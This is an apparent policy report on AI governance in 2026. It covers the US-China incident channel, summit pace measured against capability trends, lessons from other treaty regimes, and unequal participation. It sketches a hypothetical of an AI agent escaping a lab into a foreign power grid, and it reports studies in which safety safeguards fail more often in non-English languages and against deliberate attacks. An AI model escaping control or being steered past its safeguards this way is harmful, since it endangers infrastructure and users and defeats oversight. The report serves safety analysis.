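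The two statements differ even on the name. The White House called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter in practice because Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving each side's "super intelligence" models. If the two governments understand the term differently, one may not report an accident that the other thinks the channel covers.

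As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

These gaps matter because several people have to pass a warning on. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and enters a Chinese power company's network. The laboratory must notice and tell its own government. An American official must decide that the incident is serious enough to report and know whom to call. A Chinese official must then believe the warning and pass it on before somebody else in Beijing concludes that the intrusion is an attack. The September agreement provides for the call between the two governments, but it relies on the laboratory to report an accident it may prefer to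 keep quiet about, and neither side has named the officials who would handle the warning.

Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, makes a similar point using the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common idea of how to respond. The two governments may have settled some of this in private, but a channel that depends on private understandings between current officials is less likely to survive their departure.

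In September, the White House said the U.S.-China dialogue was due to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Shortly before Trump's trip to Shenzhen for a Pacific summit, Bessent still expected a dialogue there to cover sharing test methods and a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

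It is unclear whether that exchange took place, though Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks but names no mechanism. Neither that account nor Bessent's reported remarks after the trip mentions a session of the dialogue.

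Bessent did announce one new commitment. He said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than the 2024 nuclear pledge, but it is also vaguer, since "major" and "involved" could mean many things. By late November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The pledge may also be shallow, because neither army seems likely to plan on letting a machine start a major operation by itself.

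Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and on the day of the meeting Trump repeated that he opposed global regulation of AI. The talks went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging. Bessent argued that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, and the same could be said of a line for reporting accidents, which does not weaken either side's competitive position.

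### How fast diplomacy would have to move

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The table applies this formula to the UN's calendar and also shows a slower rate, METR's early 2025 estimate of one doubling every seven months.

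| Interval, starting from the Geneva session | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the co-chairs' summary | 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Until the second session | 10 | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| Until the review of the Global Digital Compact | 14 | 15 times | 4 times |

If a model could complete a ten-hour task when the delegates left Geneva, its successors could complete a task of about 70 hours by the time the delegates met again in New York. At that point, governments would begin to agree on which problems to prioritize.

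METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can work seven times as long isn't seven times as dangerous. The trend could also slow. But even at the slower rate, delegates in New York would be discussing models much more capable than those the Panel had assessed for Geneva.

The summits have fallen further behind AI progress. The gaps between them have grown from six months to nine and then to twelve, while METR's estimate of the doubling time has roughly halved. The United States and China have moved faster, since two governments can meet more easily than 190. Their leaders have met three times in 2026 and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But in Shenzhen in November, they added a military pledge without visibly filling in the details of the channel.

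How much this slowness matters depends on what governments are trying to agree on. A threshold that names a particular ability or amount of computing power could be out of date before a second meeting approved it. An arrangement for reporting accidents, or a rule allowing an institute to test any new frontier model before release, would become outdated much more slowly because it applies as easily to next year's models as to this year's. An annual dialogue could therefore still be useful if it set up procedures and left the technical details to people who meet every week.

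The Scientific Panel partly addresses the problem of pace. It has begun to publish short thematic briefs between its reports, and one on the risks of AI agents was available to governments when the General Assembly opened in September. A standing body of experts lets diplomats learn what has changed without waiting for the next summit, although they still have to act on it.

### Did the talks last by becoming less about safety?

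Dialogue may have survived because governments removed the provisions that might have constrained them, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. The summit's title changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Governments dropped the thresholds they had promised in Seoul. The United States refused one text and returned for the next, which contained no demands it had objected to. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the promises on safety became less specific.

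Some of this dilution may simply result from including more countries. Most of the newer participants have no frontier developers, and many of their people lack computing power, reliable electricity or AI that works in their language. When such countries help set the agenda, we would expect it to move towards access and skills.

But that explanation doesn't fit the lost thresholds. The countries best placed to act on frontier safety moved away from it themselves. The governments that promised the thresholds at Seoul included those of nearly all the Western countries with frontier developers, and they let the deadline pass in Paris, a year before the larger group met in New Delhi. Developing countries weren't responsible for renaming the British and American institutes either.

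Alternatively, years of undemanding talks may have kept rivals in contact until they needed a channel. China and the United States signed the same declaration in 2023, and both heard a Security Council briefing on frontier risk days before they announced their agreement. Officials who already know the subject can move quickly when something goes wrong, so the earlier meetings plausibly helped.

But the channel itself came out of trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, their countries' trade negotiators, raised AI there, and their presidents approved the result at a bilateral summit. China has never belonged to the network of institutes, where its technical officials could have got to know their American counterparts. The only earlier official US-China talks on AI stopped after one meeting. The year's incidents are also a simpler explanation for the timing, since they would have given both governments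 a reason to want a channel even without the Bletchley summit.

The case for the summits and the UN would be stronger if Washington and Beijing adopted something those talks had produced, such as a definition of a serious incident or a method for testing models. Nothing the two governments have published so far shows that they have. The UN could still adopt something from them instead. If they agreed on a threshold for reporting accidents, the UN Dialogue could offer it to other countries in May. A country whose hospital or power grid had been hit by an escaped agent would then at least have a standard to cite when it asked for a warning.

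## What do other global regimes show about binding and non-binding rules?

International rules on AI are only a few years old, but governments have decades of experience with rules on money laundering, the ozone layer, climate change and human rights. In those fields, making rules legally binding seems to have done little by itself. The rules that changed conduct most had serious consequences for those who ignored them, and one of the most powerful sets, on money laundering, isn't a treaty. Only some of the conditions that made those rules work exist for AI.

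### What 224 studies found about treaties

Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada led the broadest study of whether treaties work, published in *PNAS* in 2022. His team spent ten years on it, searching 11 databases and 24,096 records to find 224 statistical evaluations of treaties, according to his account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, calls it an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.

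The evaluations measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This mixes the size of an effect with how precisely researchers measured it. A 2 percent improvement with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4, while a 10 percent improvement with a standard error of 5 scores only 2. The results are therefore better evidence on whether treaties had an effect than on how large it was.

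*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. The main world trade agreement, which was not about children, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign treaties like the Convention for the diplomatic reward, knowing that they will face little penalty for a breach.

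The team also found that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, which Poirier defines as specific sanctions or consequences that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference for these treaties. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

This is discouraging for AI governance, because the existing AI agreements rely almost entirely on oversight and transparency. The study's findings about negotiations are also discouraging for the UN's AI dialogue. Treaties tended to have less effect the more countries negotiated them, and those from UN agencies had no measurable effect, while those from economic bodies such as the OECD did. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a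 Beijing-based organisation, nevertheless proposes a framework with the UN at its centre. The difference between UN treaties and those from economic bodies may come from their subjects rather than the forum, since governments mostly take trade to economic bodies and human rights to the UN.

### How much weight the study can bear

Every agreement in the study is a treaty, so it can't show directly whether binding agreements work better than non-binding ones. Its closest evidence is about timing. Evaluations found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. If legal duty were what changed conduct, we would expect some effect when the duty began. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contact between officials, may matter more.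 But governments may also change their laws early because they expect a treaty to bind them, so the timing doesn't prove that the legal form is irrelevant.

Governments also choose which treaties to join, which can bias the results, just as it can when companies choose whether to sign AI pledges. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this bias is real but argues that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and constrain them afterwards. The same problem affects the finding on enforcement. Sanctions would look more useful than they are if governments accept them mainly where they expect to comply, and less useful than they are if governments add them where the temptation to cheat is strongest.

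Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that some newer studies credit human rights treaties with improvements that may instead reflect a longer-term trend. Their criticism supports Hoffman's pessimism about these treaties, but it also shows how much estimates of the treaties' effects depend on the method used.

Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the evidence must be better and broader, and that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show whether they worked. The evidence doesn't justify calling these treaties failures. An average can also hide a great success, and the environmental treaties include the one that saved the ozone layer.

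Trade treaties are probably an exception because of the problem they solve. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange concessions, so each has something to withdraw if the other cheats. When a government tortures its own citizens, its treaty partners have no such concession to withdraw. The article places disarmament between trade and human rights because every state cares whether the others comply, which makes independent inspection important. Restraint in frontier AI is most like disarmament, while mutual acceptance of safety tests is more like trade.

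### Four fields, five agreements

Details of individual regimes help separate legal form from the features that usually come with it. Climate has two entries because governments changed their approach.

| | Money laundering: FATF standards | Ozone: Montreal Protocol | Climate: Kyoto Protocol | Climate: Paris Agreement | Human rights: Helsinki Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding | Treaty | Treaty with binding targets | Treaty, but no duty to meet the targets | Non-binding |
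| Membership | About 40 members write rules for more than 200 jurisdictions | Began with the main producers, later universal | Broad, but only industrialised countries had targets | Nearly universal | 35 states |
| Monitoring | Peer review and site visits | National reports and independent atmospheric measurements | National reports and expert review | National reports and expert review | Citizens' groups and review conferences |
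| Cost of breach | Public listing, after which banks pull back | Trade limits for outsiders, possible loss of rights for members | A larger cut in the next period | Criticism | Criticism |
| Help for poor countries | Advice and training | A dedicated fund and later deadlines | Investment in emission-cutting projects | Climate finance | None |
| Result | Listed countries reform, but the effect on crime is unclear | Near-complete phase-out | Members mostly complied while world emissions rose | Pledges fall short of the goals | Dissidents gained a standard to cite, and many went to prison |

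### Money laundering: banks enforce a non-binding standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that the G7 created in 1989. It issues 40 recommendations on how countries should stop criminals and terrorists from moving money. No treaty obliges countries to follow them, but officials from other countries review each country's compliance, and FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists.

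The "grey list" is for governments that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline and to accept closer monitoring, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The "blacklist" is for those that don't cooperate, and at the end of October 2026 it consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other states to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make extra checks on dealings with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

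Grey-listing works because banks respond to it, even though it doesn't forbid any transaction. The US Treasury tells American financial institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their legal obligations and risk policies. A bank may then decide that a customer in a listed country costs more to check than it brings in, and close the account. FATF itself has no power to punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies with lessons for AI, notes that many international bodies lack direct enforcement powers and may rely on national or other institutions.

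Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated how grey-listing affects a country's capital flows. They used quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because investors might leave a country for many reasons, they started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as interest rates and credit ratings, and used a statistical method called the lasso to select those that best predicted capital flows or grey-listing. They then compared flows around a listing with flows at other times, holding the selected variables constant.

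They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that means about $1.9 billion less coming in per quarter around the time of the listing.

The true effect may be smaller. The estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and it drops to 4.8 percent with a window of one quarter on either side. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the main sample had been on the list, and listings made up about 0.7 percent of the observations. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had done in anticipation, and estimated a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For the same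 country, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Even the lower estimate is a large penalty for ignoring a recommendation, and governments work hard to get off the list. FATF removed Algeria and Namibia in June 2026, after successful site visits, and Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco in October. It also warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. Lagarda and Verastegui measured flows of money and say that their results don't show whether money laundering fell. They also cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance, with real economic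 costs.

FATF does poorly on inclusiveness. Its standards apply across a network of more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026), but only about 40 members approve them, by consensus. According to U4, a Norwegian centre for research on corruption, other countries can take part through regional bodies and public consultations. None of the 65 jurisdictions that FATF listed between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7. In *Legitimacy of power exercised by FATF*, Otudor and Bagheri (2024) say the membership appears discriminatory and argue that opening it up would improve compliance.

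Rich places such as Monaco have been grey-listed, but Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI, adds that standardised criteria ignore how few resources some countries have to meet them. In October 2024, FATF responded by changing its criteria to focus on countries that pose more risk to the financial system and to ease the pressure on the least developed, according to Vixio's *FATF Overhauls Greylist Rules To Help Poorer Nations* (2024). The change did not give a vote to the countries that must follow FATF's rules without helping to set them.

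Market leverage made this regime work. Nearly every country needs access to the large financial centres, whose governments run FATF. Control over advanced chips, cloud computing and large consumer markets gives similar leverage in AI, but it is strongest against countries that have little frontier AI. A FATF-style list could probably push a small state to supervise the data centres on its territory. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, could ignore one much more easily, and the United States could also keep itself off any list it helped write.

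### Ozone: a treaty with trade limits and a fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals, which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. *Lessons for COP30* reports that 98 percent of these chemicals have been phased out worldwide. If treaties generally had no effect, this result would be an exception that needs explaining.

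Only 46 countries initially ratified the Montreal Protocol, but they included all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The number of members is a poor measure of a treaty's reach. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* instead uses the members' share of world GDP, so the absence of the United States alone lowers the UN biodiversity treaty's score to 0.71 out of 1. For an AI agreement, the members' share of frontier developers would be an even better measure.

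The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. This gave outsiders a reason to join because, in Barrett's terms, members had a benefit they could withhold. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving CFC factories to countries without limits, because the factories would have lost their best customers.

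Trade limits alone would have been hard on poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet the original limits. In 1990 governments also agreed to create a fund that pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Developed and developing countries have equal seats on its executive committee, and a disputed decision needs a majority of both groups. China and India had refused to join without financial help, and both joined within two years of the agreement on the fund. This is good evidence that the money mattered, although both countries also faced the trade limits by then.

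The Montreal Protocol's monitoring has had one serious test, in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about 25 percent since 2012. They detected the rise through air measurements. A system based only on national reports might have missed it for years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern Asia, and investigators found illegal production and use in China's foam industry. China quickly began a nationwide enforcement effort.

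The Montreal Protocol's legal form also contributed. A two-thirds majority can tighten the phase-out schedule for chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds all members, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. A treaty with such a rule can therefore be quicker to revise than a declaration that needs everyone's agreement.

But the ozone problem was unusually easy. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes how scholars distinguish "benign" problems, on which states want much the same thing, from "malign" ones, on which their interests diverge. Some scholars call ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which would help explain why the Community met its targets quickly. Substitutes for CFCs were available or within reach, and some CFC manufacturers could expect to sell them.

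Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few producers, perhaps even fewer. Developers' conduct is only partly measurable, since outsiders can count chips and see large data centres but can't detect a dangerous ability from the air. AI differs most in its lack of substitutes. A refrigerator with another coolant still keeps food cold, but a developer that gives up its most capable model has no equally capable safe model to sell instead. The ozone approach therefore fits narrow precautions better than a general slowdown. Filters that block help with biological weapons, for example, leave almost all of a model's commercial value intact.

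### Climate: from binding targets to self-set ones

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty.

A country could avoid the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing its emissions target by leaving. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011, before its compliance was assessed. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined to take on targets for the second period. Countries that stayed mostly complied, some of them by buying emission credits. Several former communist countries had targets well above their actual emissions because their heavy industry had collapsed. This is the pattern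 Downs and Barrett warned of, in which members comply well but cooperate little.

The Paris Agreement of 2015, which nearly every country joined, is a treaty that lets each government set its own climate target. Governments are legally required to submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but not to reach the target. The agreement's compliance committee can't punish anyone.

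The Paris Agreement has lasted better than the Kyoto Protocol. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) records that the United States left in 2020, came back in 2021, and gave notice of a second withdrawal in January 2025. The other members carried on both times. The agreement has been less successful at limiting warming. Governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but in 2025 the UN estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if they carried out their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under their existing policies.

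Those estimates were between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and they have fallen since. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to the agreement, because solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade. Government policy helped bring those prices down, but much of that policy predated the agreement.

Wide membership and a regular cycle of new pledges kept the Paris Agreement going, and AI diplomacy could easily copy both. The summits and company frameworks already work rather like this. But climate pledges have a common unit, so anyone can add up the promised tonnes and see that they fall short, which gives campaigners, journalists and other governments something to press for. There is no way to add up 12 safety frameworks that each define risk differently. Without common measures, AI pledges could fall short as climate pledges do, and pledge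 and review would lose its main strength under Paris, which is that outsiders can measure the shortfall.

Climate pledges also get easier to keep as clean energy gets cheaper, whereas cheaper computing lets more developers build dangerous AI models and, as Gan's model of a pause showed, makes it more tempting to break a promise to stop.

### Helsinki: citizens hold governments to a political promise

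The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a bargain between the Soviet bloc and the West. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return it accepted passages on human rights and on contact between people across the Iron Curtain. Soviet leaders could reasonably expect to ignore these passages, since the Act wasn't a treaty and no court could apply it.

But the 35 governments had also promised to publish the Final Act, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record their government's violations of it. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents issued Charter 77, which called on their government to respect the rights it had endorsed. These groups sent their evidence abroad, and Western governments raised it at the review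 conferences that the Final Act had called for.

The Soviet Union had ratified a binding treaty on many of the same rights, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1973. We can therefore compare the two agreements for the same government and the same conduct. The non-binding Helsinki Final Act attracted more attention, probably because it came with publicity, regular conferences, and a link to trade and security talks that Moscow cared about. The Covenant also had some use. Charter 77 cited both agreements and pointed out that the Covenant had become part of Czechoslovak law.

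The groups faced severe repression. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, he spent years in a labour camp and in exile, and the last free members of the Moscow group disbanded it in 1982. Large improvements came only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had many reasons to reform besides the Final Act. The Act gave dissidents a standard and an audience, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the end of communist rule.

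Employees of AI companies could play a similar part, because they can see conduct that outsiders can't. More than a thousand have signed a public statement asking for help in slowing down together. They could do more with a text that made definite promises. The Seoul commitments, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, are specific enough for an employee to say that a company has broken one. Independent groups have far less freedom to do this in China than in the United States or Europe, so the pressure would fall unevenly on the two leading powers.

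### Does legal form matter less than consequences?

These cases seem to suggest, though they don't prove, that monitoring, consequences and finance matter more than whether a text is binding. The Kyoto Protocol lost members even though it was binding, while governments change their laws to meet FATF's non-binding standards. But a few famous cases can be chosen to support almost any view, and these differ in several ways besides whether they are binding.

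The contrast between FATF and Kyoto also doesn't cleanly separate non-binding rules from binding ones. FATF's recommendations don't bind states, but banks respond to its lists partly because they are bound by national laws on money laundering. An American bank that ignored a listing could face action from an American regulator. In the ozone case too, binding national rules controlled what companies could make and import. Both of the regimes with real consequences therefore involved legal duties, even though only the ozone regime was a treaty. The evidence supports the narrower claim that whether an international agreement is binding matters less if somebody can impose penalties under national law.

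Monitoring without consequences has a weak record, as Hoffman's team found for treaties in general. In global health, for example, the binding International Health Regulations require governments to report each year on how well they comply. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* says that experts routinely question the reliability of these reports because governments can manipulate them. Independent evaluations could correct this, but they are voluntary and too few countries have had them. AI companies' reports under the G7 code are open to the same manipulation because nobody checks them, and the companies have no legal duty to report.

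Banks closed accounts in response to FATF's reviews, and the Chinese government sent inspectors to factories in response to the measurements of CFC-11. The reviews and measurements changed conduct because of these responses, and might have achieved little if no one had been both able and willing to act on them.

The case for finance rests mainly on the ozone fund. It is strongest where a government is willing to act but can't afford to, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Frontier developers don't have that problem, so an AI fund would mostly help with inclusion, by giving countries without frontier developers a reason to take part and the means to apply the rules.

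Countries that break FATF's rules face a heavy penalty, but most of the countries subject to it had no vote on the rules. Nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, which imposes no penalty for missing a target. The ozone regime came closest to combining real consequences with a real role for poorer countries. It started with the main producers, used trade restrictions to bring in other countries, and gave developing countries extra time to comply, funding, and half the seats on the committee that managed the funding. An AI regime could copy that sequence only if the United States and China agreed to start it, since no group of producers without them would be large enough.

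## Which countries are left out, and does their absence make AI less safe?

Almost every country can now attend a global meeting on AI, but few help write the rules and safety tests, and fewer still could apply them. This exclusion probably matters little for the risks that arise while developers build a frontier model, because few countries have such developers. It matters more once people everywhere use the model, because safeguards built mainly in English often work less well in other languages, and many of the affected countries have no way to test for this.

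### 118 countries in none of seven initiatives

The best-known count of who is missing comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It covers seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
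- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

"Governing AI for Humanity", a 2024 UN report, examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none, nearly all of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
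|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The total depends heavily on which initiatives the advisory body chose. The G7 and the G20 have closed membership, so most countries could not have joined their texts. The body also left out UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and including any one of these would have brought the number close to zero. The count accurately reflects membership in the groups that moved first on AI, but it is a poor measure of how many countries had never endorsed any text on AI.

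Since 2024, most of the countries that had been left out have gained a seat in at least one forum, mainly the UN Dialogue in July 2026, but influence has spread less widely. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that India and the African Union actively helped shape the Paris summit, but also that a small number of countries dominate agenda-setting and more than 100 have no meaningful voice.

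### Who writes the texts and the tests

Expert panels are the most international part of AI governance. The UN advisory body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the scientific assessment that began at Bletchley. Most governments nominated nobody to the report, but the panels include people from poorer countries.

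The bodies that decide how to test AI include fewer countries. The network of safety institutes still had the same ten members in July 2026, none from Latin America. That month it completed its first best-practice guidance, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how independent evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. Evaluators in other countries will probably use it too, although their governments had no part in writing it.

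Kenya's membership has had some effect on what the network tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network built its test of AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Almost all of the roughly 156 tasks came from existing public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. This contribution is modest, but it is better evidence of inclusion than attendance at a summit, because the test would have been different without Kenya.

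Companies set many of the practical standards, and poorer countries have even less say in those. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that even the more inclusive industry groups have at most a few hundred members, mainly from developed countries. Only large companies have the resources to take part in many forums at once.

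### Who could act on a rule

A government also needs people, institutions and equipment to apply the rules it agrees to. The broadest data on this come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition appeared in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. A local researcher in each of 135 countries collected evidence on laws, policies and what governments did to carry them out. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives an average score of 55 out of 100 for the Global North, 27 for the Global South and 22 for Africa.

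Countries in the Global South are adopting policies quickly. On average, their frameworks now cover 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. The average in the North rose from 8.2 to 11.1, so the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4 even though the South's coverage grew faster in percentage terms. In the South, 78 percent of framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the North. Researchers found evidence of implementation for only 45 percent of active frameworks in the South.

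This index mostly concerns human rights and public policy, so a high score doesn't mean that a country has power over AI developers. Brazil scores 63 and Chile 62, both well ahead of the United States at 53, and Nigeria is slightly ahead of China. Brazil may well have better rules for protecting its citizens than the United States does, but it can't order an American company to delay a model.

Computing power is more concentrated than policy. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts AI supercomputers that governments own or back. In 2025 China had 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27. Latin America and the Caribbean had eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. A company announced plans for Africa's first dedicated "AI factory" only in March 2025.

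These are counts of machines, which differ greatly in size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing. A government that only wants to test models could rent enough computing, since testing takes far less than training. A shortage of specialists may be harder to overcome. UNCTAD notes that skilled workers typically move from developing to developed countries, and that 70 percent of North American graduates with AI-related doctorates worked in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A regulator in Nepal will have trouble hiring such people if even wealthy universities struggle to keep them.

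Small countries also have little to bargain with. UNCTAD argues that technology companies may want to cooperate with governments in large markets but have less need to cooperate with those in smaller ones. Even a well-staffed regulator in a small country might therefore be unable to get early access to a model.

### How well do safeguards work outside English?

The most direct evidence that exclusion could reduce safety comes from tests of AI models in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an early experiment, from 2023, in which Yong, Menghini and Bach tested a widely used model. The model's safeguards failed for less than 1 percent of unsafe requests in English, but for 79 percent in low-resource languages, which have little training data.

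More recent tests have found smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one of Meta's small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 9.3 percent of its answers in the other five languages were unsafe (35 out of 375). The rates ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali.

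The gap in that test is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 75 English requests, the model could have a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent and still produce no failures. The 375 answers in other languages are not independent, because they respond to translations of the same requests. Another AI model graded the answers, and no native speakers checked whether it made more mistakes in some languages than in others.

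*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the safety institutes' joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and deliberate attempts to defeat the models' safeguards. Human graders who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

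On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85 percent of the time and the other 74 percent. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin also lagged behind English, so the problem isn't limited to languages with few resources. Both models did worst against deliberate attacks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

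The later test of agents found no consistent pattern by language. Seah and colleagues report that, across English and eight other languages, one agent behaved acceptably in 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in 23 percent. The first agent did better in English than in the other languages, but the second did not. Some failures were harmless tasks done badly, so the failure rates overstate how often the agents did something dangerous.

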